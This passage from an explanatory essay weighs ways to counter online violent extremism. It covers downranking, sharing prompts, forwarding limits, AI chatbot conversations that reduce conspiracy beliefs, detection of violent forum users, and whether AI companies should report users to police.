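The method still has an advantage over removal because it reaches people who actively seek the material. In the survey by Schumann and colleagues, these people expressed the most support for violence. The method could also reach some of the 40% of gore-website visitors who arrive through search engines. But its operators have to know which words to buy, and the white nationalists in Golebiewski and boyd's account switched to a new phrase when the old one stopped working for them.

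### Showing a post to fewer people

Downranking means showing an item to fewer people without removing it. In January 2019 YouTube said it would stop recommending borderline videos. That December it reported that the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average.

An independent study by Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) found a smaller effect. They trained a classifier to identify conspiracy videos among more than eight million YouTube recommendations collected over 15 months. Chaslot is the former YouTube engineer whose program helped to start the "rabbit hole" debate. By early 2020, recommendations of conspiracy videos were about 40% less common than when YouTube announced the change, though the drop varied by subject. This figure measures recommendations to a visitor who had not logged in, while the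 earlier figure measures minutes watched. Both mostly concern misinformation.

YouTube's change affected people who might have come across a borderline video by accident. It did not change the subscriptions and outside links that Chen and colleagues found were leading viewers to extremist channels, so it mainly protected people who were already at low risk.

The best evidence that ranking can change attitudes comes from a 2024 experiment on X, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or anti-democratic content, including partisan hatred, distrust and support for political violence, and a post with at least four of them counted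 as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension changed some people's feeds for a week, pushing hostile posts down for one group and inserting extra ones for another.

Before and after, participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

| | Hostile posts seen, compared with an unchanged feed | Change in warmth | 95% confidence interval |
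|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts pushed down | 91% fewer | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| Hostile posts added | 23% more | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Two degrees is small on a scale of 100, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that American partisans took about three years to grow that much colder towards each other. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X, which weakens the argument that a calmer feed must drive users away, but they add that a larger study might find a small loss.

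The design suits a problem that hash matching and terrorism classifiers handle badly. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw, rather than one post in 10,000, so false alarms did not far outnumber correct flags. Mistakes also did less harm, because anyone who scrolled far enough could still see a post that the extension had pushed down.

The study has substantial limits. Experts consulted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that the volunteers used X in a browser rather than the app, that the study took place during a heated election campaign, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasted. A post also needed four of the eight features to qualify, so a blunt call for violence with no other hostile content would not have counted.

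The main objection in principle to downranking is that it reduces the reach of lawful speech without anyone noticing. Authors whose post reaches a tenth of its usual audience may never find out, so they may not know to complain as they could if it were removed. The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to address this by requiring platforms to tell users when and why they restrict a post's visibility.

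### Slowing down sharing

A platform can also interrupt people when they are about to share a post, most simply by asking whether they are sure. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 of their own experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that a reminder about accuracy reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10% relative to those who saw no reminder. TikTok reported in 2021 that a warning on videos with unverified claims cut the rate at which viewers shared them by 24%. In a test by researchers working with Twitter, people prompted when they were about to post something offensive went on to post 6% fewer offensive tweets than those who were not prompted.

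A small cut in direct responses can produce a larger cut in total posts, because responses lead to further responses. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, the median discussion under #climatescam had a potential harm of 0.75, so each post led to four in total, counting itself. If a prompt cut direct responses by 24%, the potential harm would fall to 0.57 and the total to 1/(1 − 0.57) ≈ 2.3 posts, a drop of about 42%. In the same model, removing every harmful post after an hour prevents 47%. The comparison favours the prompt, because it assumes that TikTok's result would carry over to every response to every harmful tweet, but it shows why a weak measure can rival a stronger one if it takes effect sooner.

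Prompts probably work best on people who share without thinking. Someone who posts an execution video to glorify the killers knows what it is, so a question about its accuracy is irrelevant. None of these experiments tested terrorist content, and there is little reason to expect a 24% drop among committed supporters.

Limits on resharing can slow the spread of content without relying on users' good intentions. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped people from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times, and the company reported a 70% fall in such messages. The rule relies on a counter attached to the message, so it works on encrypted messages too. A determined user can get around it by copying the text into a new message, or by saving a video and sending it again.

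Less forwarding does not necessarily change opinions. In a study of about 23,000 people, Guess and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users for three months around the 2020 US election. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers found no measurable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

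A platform can also use a "circuit breaker", which pauses the spread of a fast-growing post while a moderator reviews it. This would make good use of scarce moderators, because fewer than one in 50 of the removed Facebook posts that Goldstein and colleagues studied went viral, but those posts drew almost half of the engagement.

Limiting a post's spread before it has been checked risks holding back something true when it matters most. In October 2020 Facebook limited the spread of a *New York Post* story about the laptop of Hunter Biden, son of the presidential candidate Joe Biden, while it waited for fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Congress in 2024 that the company should not have done so and no longer demotes posts in the US while awaiting a check. A pause on footage of a shooting is easier to defend than a pause on a political story, although news reports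 of the shooting would contain the same footage.

### Arguing with a chatbot

All these measures try to keep material away from people or make them warier of it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied people who already believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory, gave their reasons for believing it and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory using evidence that addressed their reasons. Others talked to the AI about an unrelated subject.

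Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Many people would remain believers after a drop of that size, since someone who started at 80 would end at about 64, above the midpoint of 50. But most earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs achieved less, and the conversations also weakened belief in theories that nobody had discussed.

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published a formal warning about the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern*, the researchers had not applied their rules for excluding participants consistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data from that September cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not involved, told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that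 found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments. The finding looks solid, though many of the follow-up studies share authors with the original.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, looked for the reason it works. In two experiments with 2,193 American believers, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

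| What the researchers changed | Did belief still fall about as much? |
|---|---|
| The AI informed people and did not try to persuade them | Yes |
| The AI wrote replies about half as long | Yes |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | Yes |
| The researchers presented the exchange as a debate | Yes |
| Participants received one tailored message and no conversation | Yes |
| The AI tried to persuade people without facts or arguments | No, much less |

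Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the evidence itself, rather than from rapport or the novelty of talking to a machine. Two other studies support this. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are machines. The result for single messages matters in practice because a platform could show someone one well-aimed reply far more easily than it could draw them into a debate.

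The conversations also work on new rumours and on political beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested them in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 472 and 1,042 believers respectively. Belief fell in both experiments. One to two months later, participants were less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories in only some of the analyses. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested the conversations on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and those with the strongest beliefs changed the most.

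These studies cover people who agreed to take part. In the first of the 2026 experiments, the researchers dropped 1,828 of 3,988 survey responses because the respondent had not described a conspiracy theory. Those who remained had volunteered for a paid survey and read the AI's replies to the end. A believer on an extremist forum would have to want the conversation, or at least be willing to stay in it.

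The same technique can also spread false beliefs, as the earlier experiments with chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories showed. But Costello and colleagues did find one advantage for debunking. It had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while promoting the theory had little effect.

No published trial appears to have tested these conversations on violent extremists. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, an ADL report by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, comes closest. Such theories are central to neo-Nazi ideology, but most people who believe them will never attack anyone. According to The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026), ThroughLine, which directs chatbot users to crisis support when they seem at risk of self-harm, is exploring a service for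 people drawn to violent extremism. In April 2026 it was still discussing this with the Christchurch Call, an anti-extremism initiative set up after the 2019 attack.

Results with extremists may be weaker. If the method persuades people through facts, it should help most when a false factual belief sustains their commitment. It would do less for the recruits McCauley and Moskalenko describe who followed a friend or wanted revenge, because correcting their facts would not remove the friend or the anger. It is more likely to help someone who is still deciding whether a "Great Replacement" is under way.

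### Looking for people instead of posts

Software that can find extremist posts might also find people who are about to turn violent. Research on Stormfront, the white supremacist forum, suggests that looking for the accounts that post the most extreme material would often pick out the wrong people.

Scrivens's (2026) three-part series for GNET, *Understanding Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremist Activity Online*, describes a project that compares the posts of right-wing extremists who had committed violence offline with those of extremists who had not. Such comparisons are rare because most studies look only at attackers. Scrivens notes that in most of the extremist communities researchers have examined, a small group of very active members writes a large share of the posts.

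In *Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists*, Scrivens and Chermak (2025) report that violent users posted much less than non-violent ones. The non-violent users wrote more ideological posts and more posts urging others to use violence, and they stayed active for longer. Scrivens and Chermak describe them as ideologues, who supply ideas that other people act on. Violent extremists tend to be secretive, and former extremists have said in interviews that they changed their online behaviour to avoid the police. Scrivens and Chermak conclude that investigators should worry less about the loudest accounts and more about the quiet ones.

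That advice is hard to turn into software because almost everyone on a forum is quiet. Some of the violent users did stand out. One group posted little, then became more active just before leaving the forum, mostly by calling for violence. Violent users also posted a larger share of such calls on the forum's busiest days. But nobody can tell that a burst of posts is someone's last until the person has left, and about half of users, violent or not, drift away over time.

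The evidence is also thin. The main sample has 99 users, and nearly all the work covers one old forum, while newer groups use Telegram, Discord and gaming platforms. The data do not record when each user committed violence, so researchers cannot separate warning signs from what people wrote after an attack. The data show how violent and non-violent extremists differ, but researchers cannot yet use them to predict who will attack.

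Even a far better method would face an extreme base-rate problem. If ten of a platform's 100 million users will attack someone in the next year, software that recognises nine of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless users will flag about 10,000 people. Investigators would have to look into more than 1,100 people for each attacker they found.

Early intervention has better odds when people describe a plan, and some now do so to a chatbot. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people, five of them pupils, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026). British Columbia later sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations beforehand and failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Other lawsuits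 allege that staff recommended alerting the police and that the company's global affairs team overruled them (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this, and no court has settled it. These reports do not show that the attacker had an extremist ideology.

Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, also point to attacks in Pirkkala, Finland, and in Florida, whose perpetrators may have used AI to plan them. Their organisations are developing a test of how chatbots respond in such conversations, but it will not measure what users do next. According to GNET, in nearly every attack in a growing cluster from 2025 and 2026, existing counterterrorism monitoring could not detect the attacker's use of AI.

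### Reporting users to the police

One argument for telling the police about a threat made in a private chatbot conversation is that no other user, friend or teacher is there to be alarmed by it, as they might be by a public threat. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) describes these exchanges as private, personal and sustained, and notes that users can test ideas and share grievances in them. If the company only closes the account, the person can open another or switch to a different service, and the only organisation that knew about the danger loses track of it.

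A specific plan is also much better evidence than an extreme opinion. The calculation above applies to software that tries to guess from people's writing who will become violent. Very few users name a school, a weapon and a date, and a trained reviewer can read the whole conversation before anyone calls the police. The EU already accepts this reasoning for hosting companies, which must promptly inform the authorities under the Digital Services Act when they come to suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety.

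One objection to companies reporting users to the police is that a wrong report can do more harm than a wrongly deleted post, because it can bring armed officers to someone's door. Novelists, researchers and people with intrusive thoughts all write about killing, and software that mistakes counter-speech for hate speech could also mistake fiction for a plan. A global company would also have to decide whether to report users to governments that treat peaceful opposition as terrorism. And if companies protect themselves by reporting everything doubtful, the police could miss a real plan among thousands of harmless reports.

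Reporting may also drive away the people it is meant to catch. Someone who is angry and frightened by their own thoughts may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have calmed them or pointed them to help. A committed attacker can run a freely downloadable model on a private computer, where no company sees the conversation. The Stormfront findings make this worry plausible, since violent extremists already adapt to avoid detection.

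Much of this disagreement depends on where a company sets its threshold for reporting. Requiring a named target and some sign of preparation would produce few reports and miss vague threats, while including any expression of violent intent would catch more attackers but also far more harmless people. To choose between these rules, the public would need to know how many past reports led the police to a real plan and how many to an innocent person.

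Companies could also warn one another. In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) call for AI companies and social media platforms to exchange warning signs routinely, and GIFCT set up a group of members in early 2026 to work on this. Scrivens and Chermak suggest copying Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signs of child sexual exploitation, such as file hashes and details of suspicious accounts. Sharing would help companies track someone who moves from a forum to a chatbot, but one company's false alarm could lead others to flag a harmless user.

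For users who worry a reviewer but have made no plan, a referral to a counsellor, like the one ThroughLine envisages, would do less harm than a police visit if the reviewer is wrong. But the user has to accept help, and a person set on an attack may refuse it. Reporting the user to the police also has limits, because officers can often do little about someone who has not yet committed a crime. Even if the allegations about Tumbler Ridge are true, nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack.
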